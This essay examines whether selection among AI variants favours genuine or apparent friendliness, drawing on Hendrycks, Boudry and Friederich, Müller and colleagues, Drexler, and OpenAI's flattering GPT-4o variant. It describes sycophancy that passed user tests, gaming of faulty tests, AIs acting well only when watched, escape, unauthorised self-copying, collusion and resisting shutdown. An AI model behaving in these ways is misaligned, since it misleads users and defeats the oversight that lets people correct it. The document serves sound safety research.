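# Does selection among competing AI variants favor cooperative or deceptive dispositions?

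## Variants, selectors and two kinds of friendliness

Developers of artificial intelligence usually make many versions of a system, compare them, keep a few and drop the rest. The people and companies who use AI then choose among the systems available to them. Some researchers treat this as selection in the biological sense and ask whether it tends to favor systems that act in people's interests or systems that have become good at appearing to. Work on the question draws on evolutionary theory, the history of domestic animals and experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

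In April 2025, OpenAI chose among competing variants when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many slightly different candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH on April 25 but replaced it with an older version within days, after users complained of absurd flattery. Users could also choose other companies' assistants, and over the following year many did. *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that by the end of May 2026 ChatGPT's share of the market had fallen to 46.4 percent, with Google's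 Gemini at 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3 percent. Nothing links this shift to HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn about a year earlier.

A *variant* is one of several forms of an AI system that someone can keep, copy or drop, such as each of the versions that OpenAI compared. The *selector* is whoever or whatever determines which variants survive, which may be a training reward, a developer, a buyer, a user or competition. A variant's *fitness* is how much its share of the population grows because of what it is or does.

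### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when this kind of selection occurs. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. First, individuals differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation). Second, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness). Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin described heredity more simply, saying that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. He also called the three conditions necessary and sufficient.

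The logic of natural selection does not depend on genes, and Hendrycks (2023) argues on this ground in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the conditions for it apply to AI. The paper notes that the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission, also makes no reference to biology.

Variation among AI models is easy to find. Training a model produces a series of snapshots, called checkpoints, and a developer could release any of them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on narrower material, produces enormous numbers of variants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Developers can also create a variant without any training by changing the system prompt, a set of standing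 instructions that precedes every conversation in most chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Such changes are frequent. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in October 2025 alone, and notes that editing one line meant for a rare case can alter the response to every query. Personas vary too. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users meet.

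Heredity takes more forms in AI than in animals. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does, and anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, as Hendrycks observes, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that prompts, stored memories, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights) can persist from one AI agent to the next. Writers differ over what exactly selection acts on, a question the engineer Eric Drexler has also taken up, but heredity requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

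AI models do inherit traits, though in an unusual pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a common ancestor resemble each other, and that two "siblings" tend to be more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation in an asexual species would produce the opposite, because each child would drift from the parent in its own direction and two children would differ by the sum of both drifts. Siblings can end up closer to each other than to their parent only if their changes run the same way, so Laufer and colleagues describe the mutations as fast and directed. They measured traits from metadata and the descriptions developers post, so the resemblance is in how people label the models, not in how the models behave under test. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, note that developers also borrow from rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, which tangles the lines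 of descent and makes AI a less typical case of Darwinian evolution than a population of finches.

AI versions also undergo differential reproduction. Some run on many machines and become the starting point for their successors, while others stay on a company's disk. HH served the public for a few days, and then its replacement went back to answering hundreds of millions of people.

AI meets the three conditions, but they aren't enough to predict which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who or what decides which variants reproduce. A wolf pack and a dog breeder's kennel both meet them. A prediction also requires knowing who is selecting and what that selector can see.

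### What each selector can see

An AI model passes through three stages of selection before and after it reaches the public.

The earliest selector is the reward during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that after a model has learned from a large body of text, the company trains it on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The competition at this stage takes place inside a single network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes it as a contest among cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. Each pattern gains or loses influence according to the behavior it produces.

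The reward depends only on the response and whatever the scoring rule counts. The same essay describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. If one of the tests contains a mistake, an agent that satisfies the faulty test gets a higher reward than one that writes what the developer wanted. With HH, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

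The developer then chooses what to release, and can in principle draw on a good deal of evidence that played no part in training. OpenAI uses scores on fixed sets of questions, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and long hands-on sessions by staff it trusts to notice when a model's manner is wrong. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else. Before the release of HH, the results from the question sets and the A/B test looked good. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and OpenAI released the model on the strength of the scores and A/B results.

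Developers can also look beyond a model's behavior, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers or by examining the computations inside the network. But they still rely mostly on what biologists would call *phenotypic evaluation*, judgment by observable behavior alone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that this becomes unavoidable as systems grow more complex, and that it limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports the second point. If a model does something terrible once in every million conversations, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a one percent chance of catching it. But a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily.

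Buyers and users make the remaining choices. They see their own conversations, the price, the speed and the company's reputation. They are poor judges of the answers to many of the questions that matter most to them, since people often ask for medical or legal advice because they cannot assess the answer themselves. They also choose for reasons that have little to do with the model. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States peaked in March 2026 at roughly 200 percent above average, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War, and that many of those who left appeared to switch to Claude. Huang also attributes part of Gemini's growth to its place in Google's Android phones. Such shifts change a variant's share of the population but provide little evidence about whether its own character made it fitter. Users can even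 overrule a developer's decision to drop a variant, at least on a small scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

The stages affect one another. Users' ratings become a reward signal in the next round of training, and how often users return helps decide which candidate a company releases, so users' misjudgments can influence the earlier stages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that competitive pressure was the greatest the company had ever seen. The message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

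At all three stages, people decide what gets copied, either directly or through scoring rules they wrote. Rana and Singh credit Müller and colleagues with distinguishing this "breeder" setting from an open "ecosystem" in which no one chooses what gets copied. An AI lineage that copied itself and competed without human control over its reproduction would be *feral*, like a runaway cat.

### Genuine and apparent friendliness

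*Apparent friendliness* is behavior that looks friendly to the selector, whatever produces it. *Genuine friendliness* is a disposition to act in people's interests that holds even when nobody checks and when acting otherwise would be advantageous. Neither definition refers to feelings.

Both halves of the second definition are needed. Two AI agents might buy supplies for a small firm whose owner judges each by the money it saves. While the owner checks every invoice and delivery, both buy sound goods at fair prices. They continue to do so after the owner stops checking, because no supplier has yet offered anything worse for less. Then a cheap, shoddy substitute comes on the market, one that would improve an agent's score and that the owner would not notice for months. One agent buys it and the other does not, although their records were identical until then. Hendrycks makes a similar point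 with two instructions that a company might give its AI, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law", which lead to the same conduct wherever detection is certain and carries a heavy penalty. The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states the general problem that very similar or identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

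A genuinely friendly system usually looks friendly, but not always. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. HH's flattery, by contrast, looked friendly but was not. HH praised people in full view of the testers, and many of them liked it. Watching more closely would not have helped those testers, because they were mistaken about what was good for them. The purchasing agent's owner has sound standards but does not see the revealing behavior. A selector can therefore fail by having bad standards or by missing relevant behavior, and the two failures need different remedies.

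### Deception with and without intent

The hornet moth is harmless, but it has the yellow and black bands of a hornet, and birds that avoid hornets tend to leave it alone. The moth doesn't intend to deceive them. Its ancestors varied in color, birds spared the ones that looked most dangerous, and the pattern spread. Hendrycks gives the similar example of the cuckoo, whose eggs are mistaken for those of the host bird, which then raises the chick. *Deception* in this functional sense is behavior that spreads or persists because it gives others false beliefs.

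The word "because" limits what counts as deception. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is not deceptive unless errors of that kind help it to survive. A trait can also win over a selector without deceiving anyone. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders with floppy ears, but they find this description gratuitous. The breeder wanted an appealing dog and got one, so there is no false belief to exploit. HH is more like the moth. It told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. To the extent that people preferred HH because they believed praise of that kind, the false belief helped the variant through the A/B test, whether or not HH was trying to mislead anybody.

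Intended deception requires more than functional deception does. The system must have some grasp of what it is, who is judging it and by what criteria, which researchers call situational awareness. It must also produce the false belief as a means to something else. Safety researchers worry most about the *schemer*, an AI that behaves well under selection as a means to a different long-term goal. Functional deception needs only variants that differ and a selector that can be fooled, so it can arise in very simple systems, and finding it in a model is not by itself evidence of a plan.

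### Three positions

The literature offers three answers to whether selection favors real or feigned friendliness. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and among militaries will favor AIs that deceive people and seek power, because less constrained agents have more options and will generally outperform the rest. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI has so far evolved under *domestication*, in which humans control which individuals reproduce and choose the traits they want, so even fierce competition need not produce selfish systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that selection acts on what an AI does, so very different motives can succeed equally well if they lead to the same behavior during selection.

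## The case that competition favors deceptive AIs

Hendrycks argues that competition will favor deceptive AIs because it may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises are true, the AIs that gain the most influence will probably be selfish.

An older argument, known as instrumental convergence, reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and to keep itself running, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. *Instrumental succession* objects that this reasoning presupposes an AI with some fixed goal or interest in itself, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce such dispositions. Hendrycks proposes natural selection as the mechanism. If AIs that are hard to switch off stay in use longer, they will become more common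 even if none of them wants to survive.

### How competition narrows human choice

Hendrycks argues that competition limits people's freedom to choose honest AIs, even though people decide which AIs to build and keep. In one of his hypothetical cases, a company's AI has produced successful advertisements for a year. The staff who check its work rarely find anything to correct, so the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces its detailed instructions with an open-ended goal, and may give the AI a bank account and authority over other AIs. A rival that still pays for checks falls behind competitors that don't. The pressure is greater in war. Commanders may accept a 10 percent risk of losing control of autonomous weapons if they expect certain defeat without them.

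Hendrycks also appeals to the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its successes were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. Developers accepted each loss of transparency because performance improved. This is good evidence that competition can weaken safety properties. However, transparency is not the same as honesty, and the history does not show that competition selected for deceptive systems.

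In all these examples, people select the AIs. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is unhelpful here. When a developer must pick the most competitive variant or lose the market, competition determines the choice, so on his view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

That move makes the first premise almost certainly true, but it weakens the second. The evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mainly from lions, cuckoos and parasites, whose reproduction nobody supervised, so we can learn much less from it about what happens when a breeder chooses under commercial pressure. Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection alone does not make AIs selfish. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show, for each harmful trait, why a selector under competitive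 pressure would end up with it.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent propagate its own information, whether genes, code, weights or a design, often at the expense of others. The definition doesn't require bad intentions. For example, a male lion often kills cubs fathered by another male, which makes their mother ready to mate again sooner. Genes for sparing the cubs would spread more slowly, so they would not last.

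The same behavior can be altruistic for an individual and selfish for the information it carries. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder saves a queen and sisters who share many of its genes. By this reasoning, Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it makes sacrifices for similar AIs but not for people.

This very broad category includes both an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals and one that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Some of these systems do exactly what their buyers want, so a market full of AIs that are selfish in this sense might contain few that deceive anyone.

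Selfishness also doesn't always lead to power-seeking. Hendrycks points out that an agent may spread its information more effectively by giving resources to similar successors, or even by sacrificing itself for them. Deception and power-seeking therefore need separate arguments. The argument for power-seeking is that an AI with more resources can do more for its owner, who then has reason to keep it. A company may also keep an AI simply because it is so closely tied into daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. Both effects can occur while people make all the decisions, if they give too little weight to the long-term risk.

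### Why deception would spread

If people cannot tell a useful AI from one that only appears useful, both will attract users. Hendrycks applies this to training. Developers reward a model for answers they believe are true, so a model that could answer correctly can sometimes score higher by repeating their mistakes. Hendrycks inferred that training could encourage models to tell users what they want to hear, two years before OpenAI released HH, a flattering variant of GPT-4o.

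Deception also gives an agent more options, which is why Hendrycks expects less constrained agents to have an edge. An agent with perfect judgment that only has to avoid getting caught can never do worse than one that has to obey the law, and will sometimes do better. In practice, an agent willing to cheat may misjudge the risk of getting caught, and customers may pay more for an agent they know will not cheat. The advantage therefore depends on how often cheating goes unnoticed.

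Testing does not necessarily remove the advantage of deception. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators had meant to encourage cleaner cars, but their test also rewarded cars that were clean only while being tested. Hendrycks, drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, finds a similar pattern in human history. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because many people with these tendencies restrain themselves when punishment is likely. An AI that could recognize a test might likewise restrain itself during the test.

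Overseers might be misled even if they could read an AI's beliefs. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because sincere believers are more convincing. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could likewise come to believe that a dangerous plan was safe. It would then mislead its overseers while reporting its beliefs honestly.

None of these steps requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. They need only a human selector who makes mistakes. A mathematical model by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes this explicit. In the model, AIs design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts:

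fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will go on reproducing itself unchanged. The second assumption means that good designs are never entirely lost. Under these conditions, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any lineage can reach. Since fitness is the sum of the two parts, it is highest only when both are, so the population becomes as capable as possible and as good as possible at winning resources through deception.

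Suppose two lineages each earn 10 units of fitness from their capability, and one earns another 2 by fooling its evaluators. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs then grows by a factor of 12/10 each generation. If they start out equally common, deceptive programs outnumber honest ones by about 6 to 1 after ten generations and 95 to 1 after twenty-five.

The result depends on the assumption that AIs gain more from deception than they lose. If an AI gains 2 units when deception works and loses 18 when evaluators discover it, it comes out ahead on average only when evaluators catch fewer than one case in ten. Above that rate, selection works against deception. The model also leaves out how evaluators and AIs respond to each other. Harris suggests allocating resources according to performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for fooling people,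 though AIs could still find ways to score well without doing what the task was meant to measure.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks examines whether the same mechanisms could make AIs kind to people.

Kin selection favors sacrifices for relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that helping spreads when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but the argument works with the correct version.) Because *r* is close to zero between a person and an AI but close to one between two copies of the same model, kin selection would tend to make AIs favor each other.

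Individuals may help unrelated individuals who are likely to repay them, or help others to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks such reciprocity could lead people and AIs of similar ability to cooperate, but that AIs far more capable than people would gain little from it. Similarly, people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them.

This step depends on people having lost control. As long as people decide which AIs to run and copy, they can offer an AI more descendants, so even a far more capable AI would benefit from pleasing them, though it might do so through deception. People would have as little to offer as the ravens only if AIs could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human permission.

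Hendrycks is similarly doubtful about group selection, because groups that included people would have to outperform groups made up only of AIs. Hendrycks also does not want to rely on intelligent AIs discovering morality for themselves. That would be enough only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them.

Hendrycks is more optimistic about institutions. Boehm argued that early humans limited tyranny by banding together against anyone who tried to dominate the group. Hendrycks proposes that AIs, with human help, could form a similar coalition, an AI "Leviathan", against dangerous AIs. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it could be disastrous if its members colluded against people. Designing AIs that cannot function properly unless people are doing well might prevent such collusion. But Hendrycks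 expects selection to work against this safeguard too, because a variant that escaped the dependence would have an advantage. He also recommends government regulation and international agreements, so his pessimism is mostly about what would happen without deliberate effort.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In its "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and set the criteria for success. In its "ecosystem" scenario, whatever spreads or persists becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it.

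Breeding is an established method in computer science. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the paper, gives examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions given to language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In each case, researchers chose the measure of success.

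There is no equally clear example of an ecosystem scenario with modern AI. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine write new code, test it and build on what works, but largely in closed environments under human supervision. Müller and colleagues argue that the spread of models with publicly available weights makes an ecosystem more plausible, because many people can modify and copy them without central control. The boundary is not sharp, however. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds, and they propose formally assessing how capable of evolution a deployed system has become.

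The best-known digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than thirty years ago. It was a virtual computer populated by short programs that copied themselves. Copying errors introduced variation, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so the programs shrank.

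Some programs then became parasites. Ray had prevented programs from writing over one another's memory, but a program could still run its neighbor's copying instructions. It no longer needed a complete set of its own, which made it shorter and faster to reproduce. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how hosts later developed defenses, and how "hyper-parasites" and cooperative programs appeared. The Brighter Side of News adds that cheats then invaded the cooperators.

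Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve in software without anyone designing or wanting it. This supports Hendrycks's second premise for an ecosystem where programs are selected only for copying themselves. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because the parasites gained by using their neighbors' code, without needing to give anyone a false belief. The programs also had no users to satisfy. A company's AI must at least seem valuable to somebody, and we can't infer from Tierra how that requirement would change the outcome.

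### How breeding can fail

Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe, but they do not think it is safe. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as higher milk yields and calmer temperaments. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, so farmers could breed for higher yields for centuries without losing control of the herd. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability as measured by benchmarks. Müller and colleagues argue that this ability could also help an AI deceive people and evade their control.

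Usefulness also conflicts with control in practice. An assistant that can spend money and run programs without asking permission saves its owner more time than one that stops for approval at every step, but gives the owner fewer chances to prevent a mistake. A company that keeps choosing the more useful assistant may gradually give up control without deciding to.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, goes further and predicts that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. The claim about ability is hard to dispute, but the claim about likelihood needs more support, because a more intelligent AI may also better understand what its developers want, and being able to escape does not give it a reason to try. Manipulation also does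 not require high intelligence. The same account notes that the rabies virus has evolved to manipulate and exploit mammals far more complex than itself.

Attempts to control reproduction can make matters worse. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a lineage escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria and pesticides for resistant pests. This selection can be very fast. Suppose one bacterium in a million is partly resistant, and each dose of an antibiotic kills half of the resistant bacteria but 99.9 percent of the others. Resistant bacteria are then 500 times as likely to survive a dose. They make up about one in 2,000 bacteria after the first dose, one in five after the second and more than 99 percent after the third.

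A test for deception could favor AIs that evade it, much as an antibiotic favors resistant bacteria. If developers discard every variant that fails, they remove the clumsy deceivers and keep the honest variants, along with any deceptive ones that recognize the test. But evasive variants must already exist before a test can favor them, and a company comparing a handful of candidates is less likely to have one than a patient with billions of bacteria is to have a resistant one. Reinforcement learning is closer to the bacterial case because it makes a very large number of small adjustments and strengthens whatever scores well.

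Much also depends on what developers do after a model fails a test. A developer who catches a model deceiving people can abandon it and change the process that produced it. If the developer instead keeps training the same model until it passes, anything that helps it evade the test will survive and grow stronger.

Müller and colleagues recommend measures including human approval before AI systems are deployed or host themselves, and routine testing to put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. By their reasoning, testing will favor any deception it misses, so they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized, absolute and complete.

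Deception could also turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them and could use it to obtain further capabilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers.

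## The case that human choice breeds friendly AIs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that this makes selfish AIs likely. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply to poodles, which people bred, as much as to wolves. But the tendency toward selfishness comes from unguided evolution, and so far people have guided the evolution of AI.

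The philosophers Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper after years of trying to persuade each other. Friederich had been much more worried about AI than Boudry. By the end, Friederich worried less about evolution in particular, though still about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Boudry took the evolutionary danger more seriously than before.

### Blind and guided selection

Boudry and Friederich compare evolutionary processes using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats evolution as Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. Godfrey-Smith places each evolving population in an imaginary *Darwinian space*. One dimension is how accurately parents pass on their traits. Another is whether small changes to an organism usually make small differences to its fitness, so that a population can improve step by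 step. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

Finches are a typical case on all three. Empires are a marginal case, because strong empires grow at the expense of weak ones but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because some spread faster than others but their copies don't mutate.

AI also differs from the typical case. In animals, new variation begins with random errors in copying DNA. A computer copies a model's weights almost perfectly, so variation probably comes mainly from elsewhere, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear where. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned siblings on Hugging Face had changed in the same direction, which suggests that much of the variation comes from developers who want similar things.

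The dimension of selection that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is how blind or guided it is. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with guided selection, in which breeders set out to produce a particular kind of animal. He then turned to "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed, and finally to selection in the wild, where nobody chooses.

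Natural selection and selective breeding can push the same trait in opposite directions. In the wild, a drive to stay alive and gather resources helps almost any animal leave more offspring, which is why selfishness is so widespread. But aggression toward people can end a domestic dog's line, because owners put such dogs down or stop them from breeding. Geneticists in Siberia bred tame foxes the same way.

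Biologists usually judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. AI is a clearer case. People at OpenAI developed GPT-5 and decided to release it; GPT-4 did not produce it by making altered copies of itself and letting them compete. Developers do sometimes let programs evolve, but on terms that people set. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite themselves, but Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that their chances of producing offspring depend largely on two sets of programming problems that people chose.

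Domestication in this sense does not guarantee friendliness. Some people breed dogs to fight, and a military that selects AIs for lethality is domesticating them too. The argument implies only that AIs will come to have the traits their selectors want. It is a reason to expect friendly AIs because companies, regulators and customers mostly want AIs that are helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich observe that when a chatbot encourages suicide or tries to talk a journalist into leaving a spouse, its developer hurries to correct it.

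### Competition without selfish products

Hendrycks claims that competition selects among AIs, but Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless competition between companies does not make their products ruthless. Customers decide which products succeed, and they can reward safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety more than almost anything else. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced, although early critics expected companies to cut corners as they competed to build cheap reactors.

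The same reasoning applies to governments. Boudry and Friederich point out that a state may want killer robots, but not robots that turn on their makers.

Regulation, as well as pressure from customers, made flying safer, and Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power largely to public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. Failures in these industries are also hard to hide. Passengers hear about a plane crash within hours, whereas someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. The two histories show that competition can make a product safer when buyers or regulators can recognize danger, which is often difficult with AI.

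Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a system people use for almost anything. But they argue that such wide use also means many people test and select AI in many different ways, and they see no reason why any of this would favor a drive for dominance.

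*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what a market does to a trait that nobody pays for. The experimenters gave arithmetic problems to twenty agents at a time, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market it lost 500 for each wrong answer. In another it paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules.

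After 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the second, it fell from 37 to 10 percent, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Agents in the second market were under pressure to write less because one that wrote 309 tokens every time would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth, while one that wrote fewer than 100 would make a profit. Rewording the prompts did not by itself make the agents worse. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67 percent, although the rise could have been due to chance.

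The result partly supports Boudry and Friederich. The agents became cheap because the market rewarded cheapness, and nothing suggests that they became selfish. But people controlled the agents' reproduction and still got inaccurate agents, which no customer would want. Accuracy was a *hitchhiker trait*, one that spreads or shrinks because it is correlated with what is rewarded, without being rewarded itself. Models solve sums better when they write out their working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Real customers would soon abandon a service that got nine sums in ten wrong, but they would be slower to abandon one that gave poor legal advice.

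### If AIs escape human control

The reassuring part of Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people keeping control over which AIs reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that the result could be disastrous if AIs competed for many generations without human supervision. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. It walls off a robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners use the factory to reproduce. AIs with such a history would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off.

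Escaped AIs that understood their own situation might plan their successors deliberately, much as breeders do, instead of evolving blindly. That would make the process less Darwinian but not safer, because the AIs might not choose traits that suit people.

Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice, but he expects a long struggle rather than a catastrophe. Hackers and security companies have fought over computer viruses for decades without a final victory for either side, and obedient AIs could help hunt down the feral ones. But the history of computer viruses is a limited guide to software that evolves, because although some viruses change their own code, most do not mutate at all by Boudry and Friederich's own account.

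Rana and Singh suggest catching the change early by checking whether an agent can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts or memories persist and vary, what pressures select among the versions, and what outside systems it can reach. They would also forbid agents to obtain cloud computing on their own.

### Drexler on what training selects

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler gives a different reason to doubt that AIs will develop a drive to survive. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that dies leaves no more descendants, so all its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. But in machine learning, he argues, training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a set of tasks, and researchers select the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures that reliably produce useful models. None of these steps requires a system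 to preserve itself.

Failure also has different consequences in evolution and in training. An animal that dies young contributes nothing to the next generation, while even a useless intermediate state of a network helps determine how the training program adjusts it. There may also be no lasting individual to preserve, since one AI product can consist of dozens of models that start up for a single task and then stop.

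Drexler accepts that AIs can try to preserve themselves. Language models learn from the writing of people who valued their lives and sought power, and they may imitate it. Developers could also create such goals by design or through some kinds of training. Drexler thinks these tendencies would be easier to change than an animal's instincts, because the whole system is not organized around them. The essay's main claim is that at least some ways of building highly capable AI avoid dangerous drives. That is plausible, but competing companies may not choose a safe design even if one exists.

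In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses Drexler's point to argue that language models do not really deceive anyone. A moth's false warning colors help its genes spread, but a deployed model has nothing to gain from misleading a user, because its future doesn't depend on the outcome. On this view, a model that lies or threatens someone in an experiment is imitating deceptive people in its training text.

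HH, the flattering variant of GPT-4o, is a counterexample to the extent that users' belief in its praise helped it pass OpenAI's A/B test. Drexler also writes that developers deploy systems according to how well those systems serve people. Whole systems therefore face selection, even if they have no desire to survive.

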